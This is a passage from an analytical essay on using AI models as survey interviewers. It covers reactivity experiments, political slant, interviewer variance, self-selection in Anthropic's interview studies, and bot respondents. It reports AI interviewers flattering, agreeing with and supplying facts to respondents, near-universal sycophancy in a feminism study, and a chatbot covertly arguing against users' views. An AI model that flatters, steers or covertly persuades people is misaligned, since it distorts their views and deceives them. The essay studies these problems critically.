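Word counts can also make short answers look worse than they are. Wuttke and colleagues interpret the 10 to 15 words per answer late in the chats as minimal responses without genuine engagement. Some probably are, but a clarifying probe often needs only a short reply. For example, "The security company" is a complete and useful answer to "Who do you mean by strangers?"

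A better measure would be the number of different reasons each person gives, counted turn by turn. If chat respondents rarely add a new reason after their eighth answer, the interviewer should stop there. If they still add reasons in short answers, the falling word count matters less. The same count would show whether the extra 300 words in a voice interview contain new reasons or mostly repetition and filler.

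### Telephone surveys with fixed questions

Some AI systems call people and read out the questions of an ordinary survey. Wuttke and colleagues cite Max Lang and Sol Eskenazi's (2025) evaluation of one such system. When the questions are fixed, the system replaces the person who reads them aloud but still produces questionnaire data. It can make a survey cheaper or reach people who don't like filling in web forms, but it won't collect information about the night guard if the questionnaire has no item about the guard.

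For this use, the important figure is the completion rate, the share of people who finish the survey after answering the call or starting it. A high rate would show that people tolerate talking to a machine, which is also useful for interviewers that probe, but not that the machine can draw out reasons.

The German voice figures are a poor forecast for telephone surveys. The researchers kept 52% of voice respondents. Some of the losses came from having to copy a code into a browser window and get a microphone to work, which a phone call doesn't require. But a phone call reaches people at inconvenient moments, while the German respondents had signed up for a study and could choose when to start.

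### Using interviews to write a questionnaire

Interviews and questionnaires work well in sequence. Researchers can use interviews to find reasons that nobody would have put on a list, then use a questionnaire to measure how many people share them.

To study Americans' views of the second Trump administration, Geiecke and Jaravel recruited 800 people for AI-led interviews in April 2025. The model asked whether the administration's decisions were good or bad and how those decisions would lead to the expected results. The researchers extracted 15 chains of reasoning from the transcripts of people with a favourable view and 20 from those of people with an unfavourable one. In one chain, tariffs raise the price of essentials and so cause financial strain; in another, they boost domestic manufacturing and so create jobs.

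The researchers recruited 300 new people for a closed-ended survey instead of counting these chains in the transcripts, because a person's reasoning is often close to a given chain without matching it. Respondents with a negative view of the administration saw the 20 negative chains, and those with a positive view saw the 15 positive ones.

About 88% of critics fully agreed that the chain about prices was a major reason for their view, though the published percentages for this item add up to more than 100, so at least one of them is wrong. Among supporters, 47% fully agreed with the chain about jobs and 36.5% partly agreed. At the end, 82% of critics and 76.5% of supporters said the survey had covered all their major reasons, and nobody said it had failed to cover them.

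This is good evidence that the interviews missed little that people would notice was missing, but weaker evidence about how common each reason is. A critic who reads that tariffs raise prices can easily agree, even if they had never thought of it and dislike the administration for something else. Zaller and Feldman's work suggests that a list will bring such considerations to mind. People also saw only the chains from their own side, so the survey can't show how many critics accept an argument in favour of tariffs.

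Two changes would make the second step more informative. The survey could ask for reasons in an open text field before showing the list, which would separate the reasons people volunteer from those they only accept when prompted. It could also include a plausible chain that no interviewee mentioned. If 60% of critics call that one a major reason too, their agreement with the other chains is weaker evidence that those chains are their actual reasons.

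The questionnaire can also help the interviewer within a single session. OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today* describes a survey in which multiple-choice questions follow a conversation. If someone picks "other", a language model asks a limited number of follow-up questions to find out which option fits, or why none does. In the town's survey, a resident who chose "other" as their reason for opposing the cameras could then tell the model about the night guard, and the town could add that reason as an option before sending the survey to everyone else.

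## How the interviewer can change or distort the answers

When people complete an interview and a questionnaire in the same session, whichever comes first can change the answers to the other. Someone who has just spent five minutes explaining why they oppose station cameras may then choose a stronger answer on the questionnaire than they otherwise would have. Researchers call this reactivity, a change in a person's view caused by being asked about it. An interviewer can also distort the record without changing the respondent's view, for instance by suggesting a word that the respondent then repeats.

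### An experiment with five groups

Austin and colleagues at Ohio State University, the University of Houston and the research company CloudResearch tested reactivity directly in December 2024. They randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five groups and asked them whether undocumented immigrants should have a legal way to stay and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. The AI interviewer ran on Engage, CloudResearch's own platform.

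| Group | What people did on each issue |
|---|---|
| Item only | Answered a closed-ended item |
| Item, then "why" | Answered the item, then "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| Item, then AI | Answered the item, then follow-up questions from the AI interviewer (three at most, by its instructions) |
| AI, then item | Answered an open question and AI follow-ups, then a request for a summary and the item |
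| AI only | Answered an open question and AI follow-ups |

At the end of the survey, after some questions about politics and personality, everyone answered both closed-ended items. For four of the groups this was the second time, so the researchers could see who had changed their answer.

The AI interviewer got people to say more than the plain "why" question did. On immigration, it added an average of 70 words and 0.75 reasons per person, and on tariffs, 57 words and 0.63 reasons. On average, a given reason came up in 24% of the AI-led interviews and 14% of the answers to the "why" question. The median survey took 14.5 minutes when the interview came first and under 7 with the closed-ended items alone, yet people were about equally satisfied.

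No group got several fixed follow-ups, so the experiment doesn't show how much tailoring the follow-ups contributed. Geiecke and Jaravel's comparison with open text fields has the same limitation.

### How far the answers moved

People who talked to the AI interviewer before they saw the immigration item were more favourable to letting immigrants stay than people who saw the item first. The difference was 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), or about 0.18 standard deviations, which is sizeable for an interview that wasn't meant to change people's views. There was no such effect on tariffs.

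The interview may not be the cause. Just before the item, only this group read a request to summarize their thoughts, which began "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through". Reading that may lead people to choose a more careful or more presentable answer, whoever conducted the conversation. A fixed open question, such as "What do you think?", might also have had the same effect, but no group answered one before the item.

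The experiment's data allow a cleaner test, because the AI-only group answered the items at the end of the survey without ever seeing the request for a summary. If this group were also more favourable than the item-only group at that point, the interview itself would be the more likely cause.

For people who answered the item first, the researchers measured whether the later answer was more extreme. They scored each answer from 0 to 3 by its distance from the middle of the scale, then subtracted the earlier score from the later one, so the result can range from −3 to 3. The table shows how two groups differed from the item-only group, with 95% intervals in brackets.

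| | Plain "why" question | AI follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who changed their immigration answer | 6 in 100 | 13 in 100 |
| Extra people who changed their tariff answer | 3 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Shift away from the middle, immigration | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Shift away from the middle, tariffs | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

(The last interval is lopsided around 0.045, so its lower end is probably a misprint for something closer to zero.)

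These shifts are tiny. A shift of 0.064 would result if about six people in a hundred moved one step outward and the rest did not move.

Austin and colleagues present the result mainly as a warning about AI interviews, although they note that the "why" question had similar effects. On immigration, the AI interview and the "why" question produced nearly identical shifts, and the interval for the "why" question only just includes zero. On tariffs, the AI's shift was almost twice as large, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference means little. Explaining a view, even in an empty text box, probably causes the shift away from the middle. The AI interviewer does seem to change more answers, since the extra changes were about twice as common as after the "why" question.

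Some of the outward movement may also not be polarisation in the usual sense. The interviewer had instructions to find out which way people leaned if they neither agreed nor disagreed, and any step off the midpoint counts as outward. Among people who were neutral on tariffs, those who got the plain question were more likely to write that they didn't know enough to judge, while those the AI interviewed gave more definite positions. The interviewer may have found leanings that people already had, or it may have helped them make up leanings on the spot, as Converse would have suspected.

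The same prompt told the interviewer to assess whether people were open to counter-arguments. "Would anything change your mind?" is a mild challenge, and someone who has just said "no" may feel they have to pick a firmer option later. A prompt without that instruction might produce smaller shifts.

The effects don't seem to be concentrated in one kind of person. The researchers made 588 comparisons by personality, party, education and similar traits, and 22 had intervals that excluded zero, fewer than the 29 or so expected by chance.

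Other experiments suggest that giving reasons has modest effects. In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, Blumenau (2025) had some respondents give reasons before stating their opinions on six issues in UK politics. This had very limited effects on how stable or polarised the opinions were, or on how well they fitted together.

Talking to a machine can even make people's views more moderate. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side with an AI partner ended up less polarised than people who wrote an essay alone. *Divergent Paths* attributes this partly to the partner's arguments for other views. An interviewer that follows its instructions makes no such arguments, so respondents hear only their own case, which might explain why the small shifts in the American experiment were towards more extreme views.

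### The first answer or the considered one

If someone ticks "somewhat disagree" before an interview and "disagree" after it, researchers have to decide which answer to report. Austin and colleagues say it is unclear which one is the true attitude.

One argument for the first answer is that it resembles ordinary life, where few people talk an issue through for ten minutes before they vote or answer a poll. The second answer may also contain some self-justification, because people who have committed to a position tend to recall whatever supports it. The first answer can also be compared with decades of surveys conducted without an interview.

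Defenders of the considered answer can reply that a quick response may rest on one consideration that was on the person's mind at the time, as with the teacher who wanted more government spending in May and cuts in June. An interview brings up more considerations and can clear up a misread question. Political theorists such as Robert Goodin take this inner weighing of reasons seriously as a part of democracy. Austin and colleagues borrow his phrase for it, "deliberation within."

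Much of this dispute is about how the answer will be used. A town that wants to know how residents would vote on cameras tomorrow should trust the first answer. If months of public argument will precede the vote, the considered answer may predict it better, but only if the interview resembles the argument residents will hear. Researchers could check by asking the question before and after an interview and seeing which answer better predicts the vote. For someone who has no view, neither answer reflects a real opinion, so a shift between them is noise.

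Asking the item before the interview changes what people say in it. In the American experiment, people gave about a fifth of the 41 reasons at clearly different rates depending on whether the item came before or after the interview. Tariff supporters talked more about domestic production if they answered the item first and more about protecting jobs if they started with the interview. This is a drawback of the simplest design, which asks the item first, treats that answer as the person's stance, and keeps the later one as a separate measure. Randomising the order would at least show how large the effect is on a new topic.

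### Putting words in people's mouths

Suppose a respondent says of the station cameras, "it just feels wrong now". An interviewer can distort the next answer in several ways that all sound friendly.

| Fault | What the interviewer might write | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading probe | "Is that because of privacy?" | The person says yes, and privacy enters the data as their reason |
| Praise | "That's a really insightful point" | The person learns which kind of answer goes down well |
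| Loaded paraphrase | "So you feel spied on" | A vague unease becomes a definite accusation |
| Agreement | "You're right, cameras can be intrusive" | The interviewer has taken a side and supplied the adjective |

Praise and paraphrase seem to be very common unless researchers work to prevent them. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a June 2025 voice version of GPT-4o a deliberately simple prompt and had it interview 15 university students about using AI. They coded all 428 of its turns. Of these, 27.1% were acknowledgments with no other content, 7.0% were paraphrases, and only 4.9% were requests for more depth.

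One exchange from this study contains nearly every fault in the table. A computer science student said companies might use AI to produce data and train new employees. The interviewer called these great examples and added that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes and even improve accuracy", a benefit the student hadn't mentioned. It then asked about the downsides of "that reliance on AI". The student worried that people would have to think of inputs for a machine instead of solutions. The interviewer renamed this "prompt engineering" and told the student, "you're right", so it had endorsed both the student's hopes and fears.

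Zhang and colleagues distinguish between praising a respondent's effort ("thanks, that example helps"), which encourages them to keep talking, and endorsing what they said, which supplies a position. The interviewer often did both in the same turn. Paraphrases can also distort answers, but students who felt that the machine was listening pointed to them as a reason. A paraphrase built from the respondent's own words keeps that benefit with less risk of distortion.

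Outright argument is rarer. Austin and colleagues had a language model search their interviews for it, and the model flagged corrections of the respondent in about 6% of interviews and pushback against an opinion in about 5%. A closer look suggested that these figures were too high, since many of the flagged remarks only asked for an example. But the figures wouldn't include the friendlier faults, which respondents are less likely to notice or resist.

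Coders can limit this distortion by tracking who mentions a reason or key phrase first. If the interviewer does, they mark it as suggested and leave it out of the count of volunteered reasons. If "privacy" is a common reason only when suggested reasons are included, its frequency is probably due to the interviewer.

### Does agreeing with people change their minds?

Language models tend to agree with and flatter the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic interviewer might make respondents more certain of whatever they said first.

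There is evidence for this outside interviews. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who received sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by about 1.1 points on the scale used, and were less inclined to repair the relationship. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice was sycophantic and still narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Users seemed to take information from the advice and discount the flattery.

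This is less reassuring for interviews, because advice contains information and an interviewer isn't supposed to give any. If the interviewer only expresses approval, nothing it says will bring people's views closer together again.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, come closer to an interview. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, and randomly assigned them to talk aloud with GPT-4o (November 2024 version) or to record their views without AI. They instructed GPT-4o to defend one side, to defend the other, or to keep the conversation going with no assigned stance. Gemini 2.5 Pro coded the transcripts.

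The model agreed enthusiastically in 94% to 99% of conversations, depending on the group, and reframed something the person had said in 98%. When it had no assigned stance, it counted as sycophantic in 98.2% of conversations. Sycophancy made people feel that the model shared their views, but it had no detectable link with changes of opinion.

That null result is weaker than it sounds, because only about one conversation in eleven across the three groups was free of sycophancy, leaving few to compare with the rest. The estimate is also uncertain enough to allow an effect of about half a point on the 11-point scale. In addition, people weren't assigned to a flattering or a neutral model. An experiment that did this, with the same interview guide for both, would answer the question much better.

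### Political slant without political statements

Most language models lean left and libertarian when researchers test their politics. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored models on role-play over several turns, from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of eight models averaged between 19 and 39, and the eighth, Grok, was slightly right of centre but not reliably so. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports the same left-libertarian tendency in larger models but cautions that this doesn't prove every model has a stable ideology.

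An interviewer that never states an opinion could still favor one side through its choice of questions. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measured which arguments models bring up first, how many they cover and how much they say about each. All eight models leaned libertarian-left on all three measures. On social questions, GPT-4o opened with the libertarian or left side 67.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.3% and Grok 4 58.3%.

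In an interview, such a habit might lead a model to accept "families belong together" as a complete reason for letting immigrants stay, but to ask an opponent who says "it's unfair" to justify it. Opponents' reasons would then look more elaborate or weaker in the transcripts, depending on how they handled the pressure. The extra support for immigrants in the interview-first group is consistent with this kind of leftward nudge, but equally consistent with several other explanations, including the request for a summary and the wish to seem kind.

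Researchers can test for uneven probing cheaply and without respondents. They would write pairs of opposing answers, such as "cameras are wrong" and "cameras are right", feed each to the interviewer a few hundred times, and count the follow-up questions that request a justification, an example or the other side's view. A model that treats the two sides differently shouldn't be used to interview people. A model that passes could still be biased in longer conversations.

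### What persuasion experiments can and can't show

Language models can change political opinions when told to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

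These figures are very weak evidence about a neutral interviewer, because the persuasion came mostly from supplying facts and evidence, which a neutral interviewer doesn't do. The best of eight prompts told the model to do this, and raised the effect to 10.6 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgment and draws out personal experience, is probably the closest of the eight to an interview, and it did worse than the basic instruction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a similar result from earlier work on conspiracy theories, where the chatbot's effect disappeared when researchers told it to persuade without presenting counterevidence.

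*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to versions of a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. One version quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions in another group by 0.36 standard deviations.

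The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the topic rarely came up, and 40% of the users never encountered it. In an interview the topic is sure to come up, since the respondent has agreed to discuss it for ten minutes or more. In a test from the same project that is closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced view or a rosier one. The rosier version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A mild slant can evidently matter when people are sure to talk about the subject, although this chatbot was giving its view rather than asking for theirs.

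The most worrying result for interviewers comes from the model with no assigned stance in the feminism experiment. People who talked with this model moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on the 11-point scale, compared with a control group who recorded their own views. The control group's opinions hardly moved, and it is a good comparison because those people also had to put their views into words.

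But GPT-4o had no instructions to stay neutral in these conversations, even though it had no assigned stance. In 73% of them, it brought in facts or examples that the person hadn't mentioned, which a proper interview prompt would forbid. Frantzi and colleagues also studied only one model and one topic, and good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer than good arguments against that view. Their result shows that leaving out a stance isn't enough to prevent influence, but they didn't test how much influence remains when a prompt rules out facts, praise and opinions.

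Wuttke and colleagues told their interviewer to stay neutral on migration. But everyone in their study talked to it before filling in the questionnaire, so we can't tell from the results whether it changed anyone's views. Asking respondents wouldn't tell us either, since people are poor judges of what has influenced them. In the feminism experiment, people found the model about equally persuasive in every version, although their views shifted much more in some versions than in others. To measure the influence of a neutral interviewer, researchers would have to compare the people it interviews with a group that explains its views at similar length in answer to fixed questions.

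### One model is one interviewer

Survey researchers have long known that answers depend on who asks. If a thousand people talk to twenty human interviewers, one interviewer may nudge people towards privacy and another towards cost, and some of these effects cancel out. When one model with one prompt conducts all thousand interviews, its biases shift the answers in the same direction every time, and conducting more interviews doesn't reduce the effect.

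The cost can be calculated. Let *V* be the variance of a single answer, *r* the share of that variance due to the interviewer, and *k* the number of interviews that each interviewer conducts. In the average of one interviewer's *k* interviews, the differences between respondents shrink as *k* grows, but the interviewer's own part stays the same size:

variance of the average = *rV* + (1 − *r*)*V*/*k* = (*V*/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

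Without an interviewer effect the variance would be *V*/*k*, so the term in square brackets is the factor by which the effect inflates it. With *k* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.01, that factor is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The estimate from 1,000 interviews is then only as precise as one from about 91 independent interviews.

| How 1,000 interviews are divided (*r* = 0.01) | Inflation | Equivalent independent interviews |
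|---|---|---|
| 1 interviewer with 1,000 each | 10.99 | 91 |
| 5 interviewers with 200 each | 2.99 | 334 |
| 20 interviewers with 50 each | 1.49 | 671 |
| 100 interviewers with 10 each | 1.09 | 917 |

A bigger sample hardly helps. Two thousand interviews by the single interviewer are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 100 here.

Even an *r* of 0.01 matters. If half of all residents would mention privacy on average across interviewers, individual interviewers will typically get figures about 5 percentage points higher or lower. The ordinary margin of error for a thousand interviews is about 3 points either way, and including the variation between interviewers raises it to about 10.

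Such effects are well documented for human interviewers. The University of Michigan's survey guidelines note that interviewers can increase variance more than drawing respondents from geographic clusters does. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* reports that in many countries in the European Social Survey's sixth round, interviewers affected precision more than the sampling design did. *The anchoring method* points out that analysts who ignore these effects get standard errors that are too small.

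Nobody has established a typical *r* for language models, so the 0.01 is only an illustration. The formula also treats the interviewer as a random pick from a pool of possible ones, which is a questionable assumption for a model that researchers chose on purpose. One could instead say that the study measures what people tell GPT-4o, with a fixed bias of unknown size. In either case, the usual margin of error doesn't include the interviewer's effect.

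The bias matters less for some comparisons. If the same model interviews older and younger residents and exaggerates privacy by 5 points in both groups, the difference between the groups is still correct. The errors don't cancel if the model treats the groups differently, which is a real possibility when the groups are political parties and the model has a political lean. They also don't cancel if researchers compare two years and change the model in between.

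### Estimating the effect with several models

A study with a single model and prompt can't estimate *r*, because it has no other interviewer for comparison. Randomly assigning respondents to several interviewers makes the estimate possible.

Suppose five models each interview 200 randomly assigned residents, and the shares who mention privacy are 41%, 47%, 50%, 54% and 58%. The variance of these five figures is 42.5 (in squared percentage points). With groups of this size, chance would produce about 12.5, which leaves about 30 attributable to differences between the interviewers. A single yes-or-no answer at 50% has a variance of 2,500 on the same scale, so *r* is about 30/2,500, or 0.012. This estimate is rough because it uses only five models, but it is better than having none. Spreading the interviews across several models also makes the overall average more precise.

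Researchers can vary the prompt as well as the model, since small changes in wording alter how often a model probes. In spoken interviews, they can also vary the voice. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* that changing the voice may act much like changing the human interviewer. If the prompts affect the answers and the models don't, the team can focus on the prompts.

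This approach detects only the ways in which models differ, so it misses any bias they share. That matters for contested questions because seven of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* leaned the same way. If all five interviewers favour the same kind of argument, their results will agree and *r* will look close to zero. A sixth group that answers fixed questions, or talks to human interviewers, could reveal a shared bias.

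## Who takes part, what they disclose and who holds the transcript

Even an unbiased interviewer would give a false picture of public opinion if the people who agreed to talk differed from those who didn't. Anthropic's studies illustrate this well because they include the largest set of AI-led interviews so far, and the company also surveyed the American public at about the same time.

### From 1,250 professionals to 80,508 users

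Anthropic (2025) first tried its Anthropic Interviewer system on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms (websites where people do small tasks for pay). A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 had creative occupations such as writing. Claude drafted the interview guide, researchers edited it, and Claude then interviewed each person about using AI at work, in written conversations of 10 to 15 minutes.

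In December 2025, Anthropic opened a much larger study to users of its chatbot. A pop-up invited people whose personal accounts were at least two weeks old. Within a week, 80,508 people had taken the interview, across 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes this as probably the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls that claim plausible.

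Claude asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. One main question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude also asked whether AI had already taken a step towards this, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values. Programs built on Claude then classified each transcript by one main wish and any number of concerns, and rated the person's overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7.

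Many people began by talking about productivity, but some gave a quite different answer when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible. A wish to automate email, for example, turned out to be a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. In the final classification, 18.8% of people mainly wanted to do better work and 11.1% wanted time for family, friends and leisure. Some of the second group would probably have been classified in the first if they had only filled in a single open text field.

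The follow-up question may also have produced part of this result. Asking people what hope lies behind their wish to write emails faster suggests that they ought to have a deeper one, and nobody has to be embarrassed about saying they want time with family. Anthropic doesn't report how many people changed category after the follow-up. Coding the first answer separately from the later ones would show this.

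### Why size doesn't cure selection

Suppose half of all adults are optimistic about AI, and that 3% of the optimists and 2% of everyone else accept an invitation to an interview. Optimists will then make up 60% of the sample, however many people the researchers invite. Increasing the number of interviews from 1,000 to 80,000 cuts the usual margin of error from 3 points either way to about a third of a point, which makes the result look far more certain even though it still overstates the share of optimists by 10 points.

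To take part in Anthropic's study, people had to use Claude, notice the pop-up and be willing to spend ten minutes or more on the interview. The company acknowledges that these users had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Its finding that 67% of people "globally" view AI positively therefore describes Claude users who were willing to be interviewed.

The sample also represents regions unevenly, despite the number of countries it includes. North America and Western Europe supplied about 38,000 of the 80,508 respondents. Sub-Saharan Africa, where roughly 15% of the world's people live, supplied about 2,000. Central Asia's total is zero when rounded to the nearest thousand, so the finding that 17% of people there had no concerns about AI apparently comes from fewer than 500 interviews.

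### When the product asks about itself

The interviewer was also a version of the product. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant published their transcript, which opens with Claude introducing itself as an AI interviewer from Anthropic, studying how people "envision AI fitting into their lives". The introduction makes clear who is asking, but its wording presupposes that AI will fit in somewhere. This participant still talked about a loss of control and risks to mental health, and 22% of all respondents raised jobs and the economy as a concern. Respondents can evidently criticise AI to an AI, but it is unknown whether they criticise it less than they would to someone else, because everyone talked to Claude.

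People in the first study may have presented themselves favourably. Of the professionals, 65% said that AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of actual Claude use, the shares were 47% and 49%. The gap proves little, because the first two figures are shares of people, the last two are shares of tasks, and the two datasets cover different people. But Anthropic lists the wish to give a socially acceptable answer among the possible reasons for the gap.

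The order of the questions is also a problem. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, and Anthropic concludes that hope and fear coexist in the same person. It concedes that asking about hopes first may have encouraged this overlap, but argues that the order can't fully explain it, because the ratio varies from 1.6 to 3 across topics. This argument is unconvincing because the concerns question invites people to think of what would go against their own wish, and some wishes have a much more obvious downside than others. A proper test would ask half the respondents about fears first, without mentioning their wish.

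A company with a stake in the answers chose the questions, supplied the interviewer and built the software that classified the replies. This doesn't mean the results are false, but an outside team could recode a sample of transcripts with another company's model to at least check how much the classification depends on Claude.

### The same company's survey of the public

Anthropic (2026) also commissioned an ordinary questionnaire from the polling company YouGov, which surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state, then weighted the answers to match the census, so that people from groups underrepresented in the sample counted for more.

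This sample includes people who never use AI, but it isn't random, because people choose to join an online panel. Weighting by age and education doesn't correct for this if panel members are keener on technology than other people of the same age and education. The published margin of error, 0.6 points, doesn't account for this possible bias.

The survey gives a rough idea of how much a sample made up only of AI users would understate two worries about AI. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. Similarly, 46% of daily users at work feared becoming mentally dependent on AI, compared with 62% of people who never use it at work.

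Selection can affect relationships between variables as well as percentages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which reanalyses the interviews, found that users who reported the largest speedups were more concerned about losing jobs to AI. The public survey found less worry among people who use AI more. Both results can be true, since speedup and frequency of use are different measures, but a pattern among Claude users is a poor guide to everyone else.

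The overall levels of worry in the survey and the interviews are not comparable, because the survey showed people a list of 20 possible harms, while interviewees had to think of harms themselves. In the survey, 64% of Americans were worried about job losses, nearly three times the share who raised jobs and the economy in the interviews.

The survey also found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. People who distrust these companies have a reason to close a pop-up from one of them.

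### Are people more candid with a machine?

Older experiments give some reason to expect people to disclose more to a language model than to a human interviewer. In a 2008 study, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau randomly assigned university graduates to a human telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, and checked their answers against university records. The graduates admitted more embarrassing facts and answered more accurately on the web form than to the human interviewer, with the automated system in between. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, everyone talked to the same animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things than those who believed a person did.

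These experiments are encouraging, but they concerned personal facts and feelings rather than opinions on a contested issue. People filling in a web form from 2008 also didn't have to justify themselves.

Geiecke and Jaravel used an AI to interview 422 French voters before the 2024 legislative election. Afterwards, 49% said they would rather have an AI interviewer next time, 15% preferred a human and 36% didn't mind. Some praised the lack of judgment, including one who said there was "no judgment or conflict". In the American study of meaning in life, 43% preferred the AI and 19% a human, and one respondent felt they could be "more truthful".

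The French sample was very different from the electorate. The researchers took whoever was active on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies.

| | Interviewed voters' intentions | Election result |
|---|---|---|
| Left (share of those voting) | 66% | 28% |
| Far right (share of those voting) | 14% | 29% |
| Centre (share of those voting) | 8% | 20% |
| Abstention | 9% | 33% |

Geiecke and Jaravel therefore separately report each political group's reasons for voting. This corrects for imbalance between parties, but far-right voters on Prolific may still differ from other far-right voters.

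People who say they feel free to be honest may not be more honest. The low far-right share probably reflects who uses Prolific, but some people may have hidden their choice, and the data can't separate the two. A better test would randomly assign people to an AI or a human interviewer, ask whether they voted in the last election, and compare their answers with official turnout records. People often claim to have voted when they didn't, so the more candid group should make fewer false claims.

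Recent evidence is thin. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes a pilot in which most respondents felt at least as comfortable with an AI as with a person, particularly on sensitive topics. But of the 104 adults in the pilot, only 70 answered any call and 30 completed the survey in its second wave, and those who dislike talking to machines were probably less likely to stay. Tirumala and colleagues treat the comfort finding as a hypothesis that needs more research. Wuttke and colleagues report that respondents in the German migration study rated the AI interviewer's impartiality above the middle of the scale even though they knew it was an AI, but there was no human interviewer for comparison.

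Some results suggest that people can also disclose less to a machine. Zhang and colleagues found that the lack of a human listener made some of their 15 students more open and others lazier. Some gave shallower answers because they had no person to keep interested. In the Copenhagen experiment, only students talking to the machine skipped questions. A machine may therefore make it easier both to admit an unpopular view and to avoid explaining it. In research on why people hold their views, the second effect could cancel much of the benefit of the first.

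People can also disclose too much. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment in which 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interview chatbot, and confirmed that oversharing is common. Some participants could revise their transcript at the end with help from an AI, which reduced personally identifying information without lowering the quality of the data.

### Answers that no person wrote

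Online respondents increasingly use language models too. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform admitted using one to answer open-ended questions. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven surveys and found significantly more machine-written answers in those conducted after 2022.

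The machine-written answers in the 2025 study were also more alike than human ones. This is worse for an interview study than random noise, because common reasons will look more common than they are, and the unexpected ones that justify interviewing people will become rarer. If a fifth of the respondents in a town paste in machine-written answers about station cameras, those answers will repeatedly mention privacy and crime prevention, and none will mention the night guard.

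How many respondents use a language model depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific of using a language model, but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Copying and pasting was one of the most useful signs. These rates are estimates because the researchers could not be certain who had used a model.

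The answers suspected of being pasted were longer and more detailed than the others. Judging interviews by word count or specificity is therefore risky, because a study full of pasted answers could score very well on both.

Simple countermeasures have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected none of them of using it, but the rate of suspected use on Prolific was already low, so this may be luck. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced language model use but lowered data quality. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses* suggests looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, which suits interviews because each interview contains many answers.

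Fully automated respondents are a newer problem. Xu and Malkin saw none among their participants, though they collected their data before such programs were widely available. The programs they tested themselves often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer. But in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, programs that Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built on small open models completed a test survey and passed its attention checks.

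*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) mentions a study that used a better check, based on a video, which 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17% of automated ones. If 50 of 1,000 respondents were automated, this check would stop about 41 of them and wrongly exclude about 19 of the 950 people. It wouldn't catch a person who watches the video and then pastes in answers from a chatbot.

Guven and colleagues avoided most of this by interviewing their students on site. The students used their own devices, so they could still have cheated, but they had little reason to when the reward was a free lunch. However, few people with strong views on immigration will travel to a campus to discuss them with a computer, and those who do will be atypical in other ways. A large online study could invite a small random subset of its participants to an on-site interview and check whether the same reasons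 come up.

### Details that identify people

Good probes ask for particular events, places and people, and these details can identify someone. A resident who says only that cameras make them nervous would be hard to identify. If they add that they work nights at the hospital, take the last train home and were friends with the guard who lost his job, many people in town could recognise them, even without a name.

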